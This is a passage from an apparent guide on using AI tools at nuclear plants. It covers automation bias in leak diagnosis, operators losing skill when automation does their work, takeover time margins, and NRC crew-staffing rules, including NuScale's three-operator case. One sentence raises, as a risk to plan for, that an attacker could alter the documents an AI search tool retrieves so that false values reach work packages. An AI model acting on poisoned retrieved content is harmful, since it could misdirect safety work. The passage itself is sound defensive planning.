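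The NUREG-0711 review covers applications for permits, licences, design certifications and licence amendments. A plant that adds a search or drafting tool without needing a licence amendment would probably never go through this review, so it would apply the method only if it chose to.

### A leak in the wrong place

Suppose a pressurised water reactor develops a small leak. In normal operation, a letdown line constantly carries some of the reactor's cooling water into an auxiliary building for cleaning, and a charging pump puts water back. In this example, which uses invented figures and ignores smaller flows, the letdown line removes 280 litres a minute and the leak another 120. The pump can return at most 350, so the system loses 50 litres a minute and the water level falls.

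A pipe is leaking inside the containment building, but the plant's diagnosis aid places the leak in the letdown line. Most leaks in the aid's training data were in that line, and the aid does not use the humidity sensor in containment.

In the careless design, a message names the letdown line with 94% certainty. Below it are a fluent explanation that cites three earlier leaks, all real, and a button that opens the isolation procedure. The operator accepts, closes the line, and sees the level rise. The crew take this as proof that the diagnosis was right. But closing the line also stopped the normal letdown flow, so the level would have risen in either case:

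| Situation | Leak in the letdown line | Leak in containment |
|---|---|---|
| Before closing the line | −50 litres a minute | −50 litres a minute |
| Just after closing it | +350 litres a minute | +230 litres a minute |

A field operator searches the auxiliary building and finds nothing. The shift technical advisor has read the same screen and agrees with what it shows. Humidity in containment keeps rising, but nobody has a reason to open the display that shows it until enough water collects to set off an alarm.

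Suppose the plant adds three measures. First, the operator must record a suspected location, and the reading that would confirm it or rule it out, before the aid shows its answer. She writes "letdown or containment, check humidity". Second, the aid shows the raw readings for each possible location beside its diagnosis, with humidity marked as an input it does not use. It also shows how fast the level should rise if the diagnosis is right. Third, the technical advisor works out the location from the plant's instruments without seeing the aid's screen.

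The crew now have several chances to catch the error. The operator has already named the reading that contradicts the aid, and that reading is in front of her. If she had written "letdown line" out of habit and closed the line, the level would have risen by 230 litres a minute instead of the expected 350, and the shortfall of 120 would have shown that the leak was still there. The advisor, who has not read the explanation, would probably notice the humidity.

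Such a display needs a physical model of the plant. Argonne's PRO-AID could provide a basis, since it diagnoses faults by comparing plant data with physics-based models. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) combines PRO-AID with a language model that explains the diagnosis. The operator should still see the water balance itself, in case the language model describes it wrongly.

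The measures take a minute or two of the operator's time and occupy the advisor. Engineers must work out in advance which readings distinguish one leak from another. In a large leak, the crew should skip the aid and go straight to the emergency procedures, which do not depend on knowing the location. If the humidity sensor has failed, the operator, the display and the advisor may all be wrong, so the plant can't estimate the overall protection by multiplying three separate catch rates. It would have to run the same leak in the simulator with both designs and count how many crews find it.

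## Keeping the ability to work without the AI

In the safer version of the leak example, the operator wrote "check humidity" before the diagnosis aid showed her anything. She could do this because she had located leaks herself many times in training. If an aid does this work for her, she gets less practice, and after some years she may no longer think of humidity. A whole organisation can lose the skill in the same way when its experts leave and their successors have only checked a program's answers. The plant may then be unable to carry on if the vendor withdraws or changes the tool, or if somebody attacks it.

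### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave people the parts they cannot work out how to automate, including handling rare faults. Automation also takes over the routine work on which operators used to practise, so they have less practice to draw on when they must handle the hardest cases.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. An expert who has only watched a screen for years may perform like a beginner again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day, and she will find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from her own last correction.

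Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who has not been actively involved in control also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation does not have that time to prepare.

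The people supervising automated systems in 1983 had earlier run the processes by hand, and Bainbridge also doubted that their successors would have the same skills. Today's engineers likewise learned to classify condition reports and diagnose pumps without AI. Even if a trial of an AI tool goes well with them, the tool may work badly for people who start work in 2030.

She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor, because she did not expect people to take over in time. Reactors' protection systems already provide this, so her argument applies to the slower work of cooling the fuel afterwards. She gave no figures for how quickly skills fade, so those have to come from medicine and aviation.

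### Doctors who had worked with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI program that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the program arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

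The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients may have differed in other ways and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

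Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the drop. After the program arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the sample without it, and people rarely forget a skill in three months when they use it that often. If the program did cause the drop, it more likely changed how the doctors looked at the screen. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when such a program was running, and that habit could carry over to days when it is off.

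A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of a similar program. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the program was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after removal was no real improvement on their rate before the program.

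Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, since the study tested them while they were still using AI on other days. A temporary loss would fit a change in viewing habits. But the Norwegian results are averages over months after the removal, so they would hide a loss that lasted only the first few days. They are also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after the removal, and ordinary learning over the two years could have hidden a loss.

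At a nuclear plant, the closest equivalent to these doctors is the engineer who screens condition reports. Both go through many similar cases, most of them harmless, looking for the few that matter. Diagnosing an accident in the control room is a rarer task, and several people share it.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Pilots are a better comparison for the control room. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation turned off. Even the pilots who seldom practised still scanned their instruments and steered reasonably well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position, deciding on the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Without the navigation computer, they missed 5 of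 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. None of the 16 practised navigating without the computer in their normal flying.

The pilots' performance on these mental tasks was linked to how often their thoughts wandered from the flight while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep the skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. For a reactor crew, this would mean predicting what a program should do next and checking whether it does.

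Losing part of the automation may be harder than losing all of it. When pilots broke off a landing and steered by hand while the throttle stayed automatic, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds. They missed only 2 of 32 when they also set the throttle by hand and flew without the display that tells them how to steer. Casner and colleagues suspected that, in another phase of the flight, pilots did not fully understand the automatic throttle when it ran without the autopilot. Plant staff should therefore also practise with a tool that has partly failed, for example one that has lost its sensor data but still answers questions.

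Manual skills do fade, though more slowly. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres without automation and fell below the standard for their licence. Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying.

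*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. Knowledge of how the automatic systems work and interact seemed especially likely to fade. Skill at collecting and combining information and estimating from it also seemed to fade more than skill at planning or communicating. A crew taking over from an AI needs the more fragile skills first, because it must work out what is happening before it can plan. The ranking is tentative because the groups were small, and pilots who have stopped flying lose more practice than operators who work beside an AI every day.

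Reactor crews have some protection that these figures do not reflect, because they work in larger teams and typically return to the simulator every five or six weeks. But airline pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators, and Casner's pilots had still lost skills that they no longer practised. The nuclear simulator experiments described earlier did not track skills over months, so a plant can't use them to predict how quickly its own crews would lose skills.

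### A takeover against the clock

Whether a loss of skill matters depends partly on how long the crew has to act:

margin = time available − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose a reactor has been shut down for a few days for refuelling, and its fuel still gives off 12 megawatts of heat. The pump that cools the water fails, but the automated system that runs it still shows normal flow, so the crew must notice the fault and start a backup pump before the water boils. Heating 100 tonnes of water from 40 to 100°C takes 25,200 megajoules, which the fuel gives off in 35 minutes. These figures are invented, and they ignore the heat that the surrounding metal absorbs.

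| Minutes needed | Practised crew | Crew out of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| To notice | 4 | 10 |
| To understand | 8 | 18 |
| To act | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 22 | 42 |
| Margin | 13 left | 7 too late |

The practised crew expect the temperature to stay near 40°C and know which pumps are available that day. When it rises, they doubt the reported flow and go to the backup. The other crew first suspect the thermometer, because the automated system still shows water flowing. They then have to check which equipment maintenance staff have taken apart, and they work slowly through an unfamiliar procedure. They take 18 minutes to understand the plant, which is within the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves before a shift.

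An independent temperature alarm could cut the second crew's time to notice from 10 minutes to 2, but they would still need 34 of the 35 minutes. If an hourly briefing on which equipment was available also cut their time to understand from 18 minutes to 8, their margin would be 11 minutes. In this example, keeping the crew informed saves more time than warning them sooner.

Even the practised crew has only four minutes to spare earlier in the outage, when the fuel gives off 16 megawatts and the water boils after about 26 minutes. Boiling does not damage the fuel at once, because much of the water above it has to boil away first, but by then steam may have made it harder for field operators to reach the valves.

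A plant can replace the invented times with its own by failing the automation in the simulator without warning and timing its crews. It should compare the available time with the slower crews' times, since an average would hide the crews that finish too late. If any crews do finish too late, the plant can add an automatic response that does not depend on the AI, or delay the automation until later in the outage, when there is more time.

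### Practising with the tool switched off

US operators must pass an operating test every year. To keep a licence active, they must also work at least five twelve-hour shifts, or seven eight-hour ones, each quarter. An operator could meet the shift requirement while accepting a program's diagnosis every time. A plant that introduces a diagnosis aid should therefore switch it off for part of each crew's regular retraining and testing, and in some scenarios make it fail halfway through.

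Engineers who screen condition reports or plan maintenance usually hold no operator's licence, so these requirements don't cover them, although most of the AI tools now in use are for their kind of work. A plant could give them a set of old reports to classify without the program and repeat the test each year. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose "AI-off" tests of this kind and measure the change as a rate:

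drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

If the engineers classify 90% of reports correctly one year and 84% the next, the drift is −6 percentage points a year. Di Santi and Florida argue that an organisation should not accept better results from people and AI together if this drift is negative. They tried the measure only in a computer simulation, so nobody yet knows how well it works with real staff.

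Small tests would produce many false alarms. With 100 reports in each test, a fall in score from 90% to 84% could easily be chance. A plant would need nearly 500 reports in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. It could reach that number by combining all its engineers' results. It also needs a score from before the AI tool was introduced, which it can't obtain later.

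For skills that people use daily, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. A plant could switch off its screening program one day in ten. Nuclearn estimates that screening software saves about 1,800 hours a year, so the plant would lose about 180 of those hours. But the doctors in the Polish study worked without AI on about half of their patients and still found fewer adenomas, so manual days may preserve knowledge without preserving the habit of looking carefully. The plant would have to schedule these days and also measure how well people work on them.

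Managers can also discourage practice without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they do not want to trigger alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring. Engineers will similarly avoid manual days if managers count the slower work against them. Practice meant only to keep skills fresh is better done in the simulator, since a mistake on live safety equipment could cause the event that the crew is training for.

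### When the experts are not replaced

AI can stop new engineers from becoming experts by leaving them too few reports to judge. Suppose four people share 40 condition reports a day. Over 250 working days, each of them judges about 2,500. If a program then handles 87% of the reports, the share given in the investor's account of CAP AI, each person judges about 325 a year. A newcomer would need nearly eight years to judge as many reports as a predecessor judged in one. Newcomers may learn more from each remaining report, because the program leaves the unusual ones to people, but it is hard to recognise an unusual report without having seen many ordinary ones.

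Seeing reports is not enough to maintain judgement either. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, Siddique (2026) argues that people develop judgement by predicting what will happen and then finding out. Someone who approves a program's classification makes no prediction of her own, so she learns little when the pump later fails or keeps running. Siddique also expects managers who watch an AI draft an analysis in minutes to give engineers less time for theirs. He estimated the size of these effects without measuring them, but a plant that bought the tool to save hours would plausibly have this incentive.

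The program itself depends on experienced staff to judge new kinds of fault and to correct the past decisions it learned from. If inexperienced staff merely approve the program's classifications and the plant later retrains it on those classifications, the program will be learning from its own output.

Many plants try to record what experts know before they retire. A search tool can find these records, but Siddique doubts that better access to documents can supply operational experience or judgement. Bainbridge similarly thought that people understand and remember little of their classroom teaching unless they also practise it. Recorded cases would therefore be more useful than general advice. For each case, the expert would describe the first symptoms, what she suspected, which readings changed her mind and what the fault turned out to be. She would also include the times she was wrong.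 A newcomer could read the symptoms and write down a diagnosis before seeing the outcome. This gives some of the feedback that the program has taken away, although it can't reproduce the noise and smell of a failing pump.

Recording also takes time from the people the plant can least spare, and it has to happen before they leave. A plant could have each newcomer work beside an expert for a year before using the program for the same task. The plant would then pay two people for some of that work, and any calculation of the program's savings should include this cost.

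### When the tool is withdrawn, changed or attacked

A vendor may go out of business, end a product or raise its price. Nuclearn's example has 40 reports a day at 15 minutes each, with a program handling half of them. If the plant keeps only enough people for the remaining five hours of work and then loses the program, they can screen only 20 reports a day, and 600 are waiting after 30 working days. If they are out of practice and take 20 minutes per report, 750 are waiting. A senior reactor operator would still have checked each report for its effect on safety equipment, but decisions about causes and repairs would fall steadily behind.

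Staff may not notice when a tool changes, although they notice at once when it disappears. A vendor might replace the language model behind a search tool without changing how the screen looks, and the tool would then make different mistakes from the ones that the plant tested and trained its staff to expect. An attacker could also change the tool's answers by altering the documents it searches. The separation between office computers and reactor controls would keep the attacker from moving a valve, but a false torque value could still reach a work package.

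Plants usually lend one another staff and parts when one is in trouble. This works less well when they all use the same product, because a bad update to a program used by half the US fleet would leave many plants needing the same engineers in the same week.

A fallback procedure should say who may switch the tool off, which work continues by hand, with reports on safety equipment first, and which work can wait. Staff need copies of essential documents that they can open without the vendor's service, and a list of people who have recently shown they can do the work unaided. The plant also has to work out which decisions the tool influenced before it failed. If the plant logs the software version and the output behind each decision, engineers can recheck the affected ones. A week without the tool, scheduled in advance, would show whether the procedure works.

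Before installing a tool, the plant should also decide what would make it withdraw the tool, because withdrawal becomes harder every year. Reasons might include a missed report on a serious fault, an unannounced vendor update, or a fall in the staff's unaided scores below an agreed level. A manager who knows that withdrawal would leave 600 reports waiting within weeks has a strong reason to call a serious miss an isolated case. The plant therefore can't rely on these criteria unless it keeps enough practised staff to do the work without the tool.

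### AI inside the training simulator

Vendors are bringing AI into the simulators used to train operators. In October 2026, Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported that Nuclearn would work with GSE Solutions, which makes simulators for nuclear plants. GSE plans to let instructors describe a scenario in ordinary language and have the software build it. The AI would also summarise trainees' performance, adapt quizzes to them and explain the plant's physics during a session. Nuclearn wants to use simulator data to develop advice for operators and to explore large numbers of accident scenarios. The announcement includes no test results.

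The strongest argument for using a program to generate training scenarios is variety. Crews can learn to recognise an instructor's favourite scenarios, and a program could produce many more, including some with several faults at once or misleading instruments. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies. Facing a new combination of known faults each time would be good practice in using those strategies. Instructors could also spend less time programming scenarios and more time watching the crew.

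The same tools could weaken the training. A plausible-sounding scenario may be physically wrong, and a crew that practises it would learn to expect something the plant does not do. An instructor would have to check each new scenario before use, which uses up some of the time the tools save. An automatic summary may list every late action but omit that one operator had doubts and did not speak up. The instructor should write her own assessment before reading the summary, because it can otherwise anchor her as an AI's estimate anchored the pathologists.

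Nuclearn's plan to build operator advice from simulator data could also lead crews to trust the program too much. A program that has learned from a simulator will tend to do well in that simulator, even where the simulator differs from the real plant, so crews would see it succeed more often in training than it would in service. A plant can reduce this risk by testing the program on records of real events that neither the program nor the simulator's developers have used.

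Instructors can lose practice as well. If the software writes the scenarios, explains the physics and grades the crew for several years, few people may be left who can tell when its explanations are wrong. The plant would then have moved its dependence on AI from the control room to the training department, which it relies on to check whether crews can still work without AI. A simple safeguard is to have instructors write and grade some sessions without AI, including all those in which the crew's AI tools are off.

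## Working out how many people are needed after automation

Staff who can still work without an AI tool are little help if too few of them are on shift when it fails. Managers who buy such a tool tend to start from the hours it saves, but a staffing analysis based on the work that people must still do at the worst moment can give a much higher number of staff.

### From a list of tasks to a crew

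Suppose a plant introduces a program that writes the operators' logs, searches old records and suggests the cause of a fault. The managers want to run each shift with one fewer licensed operator. Before the managers can do that safely, the plant's analysts have to complete six steps in order.

Analysts begin by listing the crew's tasks during normal operation, start-up, refuelling, equipment faults and accidents, and when the AI is out of service. They take most of these tasks from written procedures. They also watch a few real shifts to find tasks the procedures leave out, such as answering the telephone and giving maintenance staff permission to start work.

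Next, the analysts mark the credited human actions, which are the ones the safety analysis relies on. For each one, they note the deadline, where it is done and how many people it takes. Switching the emergency pumps to a new water source, for example, can't be put off during an accident the way a log entry can.

The analysts then assign each task to a person or a machine. For each task assigned to a machine, they must also name a person who will do it if the machine fails, so the task stays on that person's list.

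Once the tasks are assigned, the analysts draw a timeline of the worst credible event and estimate how much work each person has to do in each minute. The event has to include failure of the automation, because the plant and the automation may fail together. A loss of power could stop both a cooling pump and the server that runs the program. A faulty sensor could make the program's output wrong just when the crew need a diagnosis.

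The plant needs the smallest crew that can finish every task on time without anyone having to be in two places at once, with an allowance for someone falling ill. The plant then tests real crews of that size by simulating the worst event. If a crew misses a deadline, the plant can add a person, move a control to where the operator already stands, or give the action to a simple automatic device that does not depend on the AI.

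### Why a lighter workload may not mean a smaller crew

The logging and diagnosis program can take over a third of the crew's ordinary work without making any operator unnecessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that four licensed operators work a twelve-hour shift, giving them 48 person-hours for 24 hours of definite work. The program takes over eight hours of that work, so the operators are busy a third of the time instead of half. Three operators could do the remaining work and still be busy less than half the time, so the managers' request looks reasonable.

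Then a pipe breaks. The table gives the person-minutes of work due in the first 20 minutes.

| Work due | Before the program | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing the emergency procedure | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Working the controls | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Finding the fault | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Checking core cooling independently | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Alerting authorities and directing field operators | 14 | 14 | 14 |
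| Total | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| People needed | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Three people can supply only 60 person-minutes of work in those 20 minutes. That is 8 person-minutes too few if the program identifies the right fault, and 20 too few if it identifies the wrong one and they have to start again. The program saved so much ordinary work because it took over logs and searches, which nobody does in the first minutes of an accident.

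Even the figure of four people is optimistic, because dividing the total by 20 assumes that the crew can share the work evenly. The supervisor who is reading out the procedure can't independently check core cooling at the same time, so the analysts need a timeline as well as a total.

Staff who look idle on a night shift may be the reserve for an accident, a fire or the loss of an automated tool. The plant may also have counted the same people in more than one plan. Suppose five field operators are on shift. The fire plan relies on three of them, and an emergency procedure needs three to open valves by hand. Five operators are enough for either one alone, but a fire that shuts down the reactor would require both, and so six people. Cutting one field operator because a drone now takes the readings would increase the shortage from one person to two.

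Keeping staff in reserve adds to the wage bill, and staff with almost nothing to do become less alert. In its 2005 *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator Staffing Requirements* (NUREG-1791), the NRC asks its reviewers to confirm that a staffing plan leaves people with neither too much work nor too little. A plant can give reserve staff tasks they can drop at once, such as reviewing procedures or diagnosing old faults without the AI.

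### The minimum crew in US rules

The NRC sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift at US plants, so plants are not free to set this part of the crew by their own analysis. The NRC published the rule in July 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it is now section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.54(m)). Each pair of numbers in the table gives senior reactor operators first, then reactor operators. A reactor counts as running unless it is in cold shutdown or refuelling.

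| Reactors running | One reactor | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, three control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | – | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 5, or 2 + 4 if both share a control room | 3 + 5 |
| Three | – | – | – | 3 + 5 | 4 + 6 |

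A plant with one running reactor needs at least four licensed operators on site. A senior reactor operator must be in the control room, and an operator must be at the controls. When staff load or move fuel in the core, another senior reactor operator must supervise them directly and have no other duties. The NRC describes the policy behind these numbers as requiring enough people to run the plant safely, plus one more in case something happens to one of them.

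The requirement is the same whatever tools the crew use, so a plant that buys an excellent diagnosis program still needs its four licensed operators. But a plant that has been running with six could cut two without breaking this rule. The table also leaves out field operators, the fire brigade and everyone in the daytime departments, where plants use most of their AI tools. Other NRC requirements and the plant's own licence cover some of these people, but a company has more freedom to reduce their numbers than to shrink the licensed crew.

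### Asking for an exemption

A company that wants fewer licensed operators than the table requires can ask the NRC for an exemption. NUREG-1791 gives the agency's staff a method for judging the request, and it expands on the staffing element of NUREG-0711. The applicant must show that the smaller crew gives at least as much assurance of public safety as the rule does.

The NRC's method has eleven steps. Reviewers first establish exactly what the applicant wants and what role people will have in running the plant. They then look at the operating conditions the applicant has analysed, which should be the hardest ones for people, including failed instruments and displays, high or changing workload, and the hours when staff are most tired. They also look for staffing problems that similar plants or other industries have had.

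Reviewers next examine how the applicant has divided functions between people and machines, what tasks result, and how those tasks are grouped into jobs. For each task, the applicant should give the time available and the range of times people need to complete it. Reviewers also look for jobs whose duties conflict. In some traditional control rooms, for instance, the senior reactor operator who was supposed to keep an overview of the plant also had to operate controls or answer questions from outside.

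The staffing plan states how many people must be qualified and available for each job. If the company counts on help from people at home, the plan has to include their travel time. Reviewers may ask for other evidence, such as an analysis of how likely people are to make particular errors.

The NRC calls the tenth step, validation of the staffing plan, the most important. The applicant must use performance tests to show that people can do the work when the plant, its automation and the crew all affect one another. Suggested criteria in the guidance include starting a certain task within 60 seconds of an event, taking no more than 10% longer than normal on a task, and omitting no action. The reviewers then make their decision.

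Evidence on crew size can come from experience at similar plants, from crews in simulators or from computer models of human performance. With a model, analysts can compare a crew of three with a crew of four in an afternoon, but they need task times and error rates. For an AI tool that no crew has used in an emergency, they would have to guess many of these. They can try a wide range of values to see whether the answer changes, but this will not reveal a kind of error that they have left out of the model.

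An applicant changing an existing plant needs to analyse only the tasks that the change affects. The NRC adds some checks, such as whether habits from the old equipment will carry over to the new, and whether disused controls left on the panels will get in the way. Limiting the analysis in this way works well for a new pump controller, but is harder for a chat program that staff can ask about anything, because nobody can say in advance which tasks it affects.

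The NRC approved a set of rules called Part 53 in March 2026. Under these rules, applicants can base the size of the crew on analysis from the start instead of seeking an exemption, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

### Three operators for twelve reactors

The most detailed public test of a smaller crew comes from NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors called modules. One control room would run up to twelve modules. The staffing table in the 1983 rule covers no more than three reactors, and the rule also requires an operator at the controls of every reactor with fuel in it, which could have meant twelve operators.

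In 2015, NuScale proposed a crew of six, with three senior reactor operators and three reactor operators. Nuclear Engineering International reports that two crews each worked through three difficult scenarios in the company's simulator over two weeks in August 2016, and that the NRC audited one week. The NRC accepted the crew of six. NuScale then asked whether three people could do the same work.

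NuScale Power (2021) published its plan for the smaller crew together with the NRC's evaluation. One senior reactor operator would serve as both shift manager and control room supervisor. A second senior reactor operator and a reactor operator would work the controls, and the crew would have no shift technical advisor. This three-person licensed crew for twelve small reactors would be one person smaller than the minimum for a single conventional reactor.

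NuScale wrote three new scenarios for trials with two crews. The participants had helped test the control room before and had another 30 hours of simulator training, but they did not see the new scenarios in advance. In one scenario, the crew could not prevent damage to a reactor core. Another combined a severe fault on one module with further events on a second. In the third, something went wrong on every module at once, and the crew had to shut them all down by hand. NuScale also included automation failures in the trials.

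The crews completed every task that had a time limit, with time to spare. In one trial, they left an administrative job unfinished because a fault on one of the modules was more urgent. Average workload on the NASA Task Load Index ranged from 10 to 28 out of 100, depending on role. The highest single rating was 80, which a supervisor gave for frustration in the scenario with unavoidable core damage. On average, the crews correctly answered 97% of questions about the state of the plant.

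NuScale had earlier given the three-person crews the scenarios it wrote for the six-person crew. The three-person crews finished all the timed tasks, and their workload was similar to that of the larger crews. NuScale treated these results only as supporting evidence because it had not locked away the scenario files.

The trials show that three people can manage such events, which is encouraging, but two crews per scenario are too few to establish how often three people would fail. Even if both crews succeed in a scenario, the true failure rate could be as high as 78%, by the formula used earlier for simulator tests.

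The NRC's acceptance depended at least as much on the design of the reactors. In any accident that its designers must plan for, a module shuts down and cools itself by natural forces such as gravity and convection. The safety analysis does not rely on human action in these accidents. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts who advise the NRC, noted in its letter *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) that operators would not have to intervene for 72 hours. Only two human actions matter much in rarer and more severe accidents, and one person can carry out either from the control room. The displays also show at a glance whether each module is safe and link directly to the right procedure.

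NuScale could cut its crew because there was almost nothing to mark at the second step of the staffing analysis. Adding an AI tool to an older plant does not have this effect, because the fuel gives off the same heat after shutdown, the pumps still need power, and the credited human actions still have the same deadlines.

A NuScale plant would also need people on site besides the three operators. The plan assumes that an unlicensed employee will handle calls to outside agencies in an emergency, that someone outside the control room will direct refuelling, and that the three operators will not serve on the fire brigade or the medical team. If one of the three is unexpectedly absent, the plant may run with fewer for up to two hours.

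The plan also allows one of the three to be elsewhere on site, although all three were in the control room throughout the trials. NRC staff asked about this difference and accepted it because the two people who must stay in the control room could perform either of the important actions and had plenty of time.

Removing the shift technical advisor, who provides an independent check on the crew's judgement, was more controversial. NuScale reviewed the 32 tasks it had planned for the advisor and found that most duplicated the supervisor's. It gave the rest to other crew members and proposed that the second senior reactor operator could offer an independent view.

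That person would work the controls and look at the same displays as everyone else, and Skitka's pairs, who shared a screen, did no better than people working alone. NRC staff agreed that better training alone did not justify dropping the advisor. They accepted the change because of the displays, the trial results and the lack of urgent actions, which would leave the crew time to call off-shift engineers.

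The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the plan but called it a major departure from decades of practice that could set a strong precedent. It recommended adding an independent engineer to the crew during the first start-up and until operators had experience with several modules. It also warned that operators might become over-confident in the computer displays and wanted them to practise with complete failures and confusing partial ones.

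Under the conditions of the NRC's approval, a future plant can't simply reuse the three-person plan if it relies on even one operator action in a design-basis accident or removes the special displays. The trials simulated 50-megawatt modules, but the NRC has since approved a design with six 77-megawatt modules, according to Utility Dive. A company that builds the larger version will have to show that the conditions still hold.

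No NuScale plant is operating yet, so the evidence for a crew of three operators comes from a simulator. The first planned US project, in Idaho, ended in November 2023 as the expected price of its electricity rose and too few local power companies signed up.

### Converting posts into jobs

A shift post is a position that someone must fill at all hours, so each one needs several employees. A year has 8,760 hours. If each employee works 1,700 of them, the calculation is:

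people per post = 8,760 ÷ 1,700 = 5.15

A plant therefore needs about five people for each shift post. If each person spends 240 of their 1,700 hours on retraining, only 1,460 remain for shifts, and the plant needs six people per post. Under the NRC's licensing guidance, a company should similarly have enough licensed staff for at least five shift rotations.

Small cuts to a crew save a lot of money. NuScale's cut from six posts to three would remove about 15 jobs, or 18 after allowing for retraining. This gives companies a strong reason to look for savings in the control room, where a staffing mistake can do the most harm.

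By the same calculation, savings from AI look smaller when they fall on shift work. The 1,800 hours a year that Nuclearn expects its screening program to save are only a fifth of a shift post, and a plant can't cut a fifth of a post. To release a whole post, it would need five savings of that size, all on the same post and spread evenly over days, nights and weekends.

The current tools are therefore more likely to produce savings in engineering, planning and records than in the control room. A plant may make those savings by not replacing people who retire. For the tools described earlier, vendors and plant owners have reported hours saved, reports processed and faster searches, rather than operating posts removed. This is only weak evidence that no jobs have been lost, because companies may prefer not to advertise job losses.

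Forecasts of larger savings need careful reading. Nuclearn's 30 to 50% cost cut is a target, and the company has not shown how many posts would have to be cut to reach it. Idaho National Laboratory's research on modernising existing plants, called Integrated Operations for Nuclear, also starts from a target, the price at which a plant must sell its electricity to stay in business. It calculates the budget this price allows, then looks for technology and reorganisation that would let the plant operate within it.

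This is a sensible way to plan investment, and it forces a company to consider all its work together instead of buying one tool at a time. But a budget shows only how many people the plant can afford. If the staffing analysis gives a higher number, the company needs a different design or more money. Any projected savings also depend on the hours saved across many departments adding up to whole jobs, and on the plant not having to employ as many people to maintain the new systems as those systems replace.

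### How Britain tests staffing

British regulators rely less on fixed numbers. In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, published a method for chemical plants and similar sites as contract research report 348/2001. The method tests whether an existing or proposed staffing arrangement is good enough to deal with particular accidents, but it does not calculate how many people a site needs.

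In the first part, a team that includes operators answers a series of yes-or-no questions about one accident at a time. The team checks whether someone is always watching the process, whether the information needed for a diagnosis is accessible, and whether the control room can contact people outside. It also checks whether extra help would arrive in time and whether the operators could concentrate on the accident without other demands on their attention. An unfavourable answer to any question shows a specific weakness.

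The second part covers conditions that affect how well people work, such as fatigue, training, teamwork and the way managers handle change. Each condition has a ladder of descriptions running from poor practice to good, and the team picks the description that fits the site. A site below a marked rung has to improve, which may mean adding staff, but could also mean getting a better radio or moving paperwork to another department.

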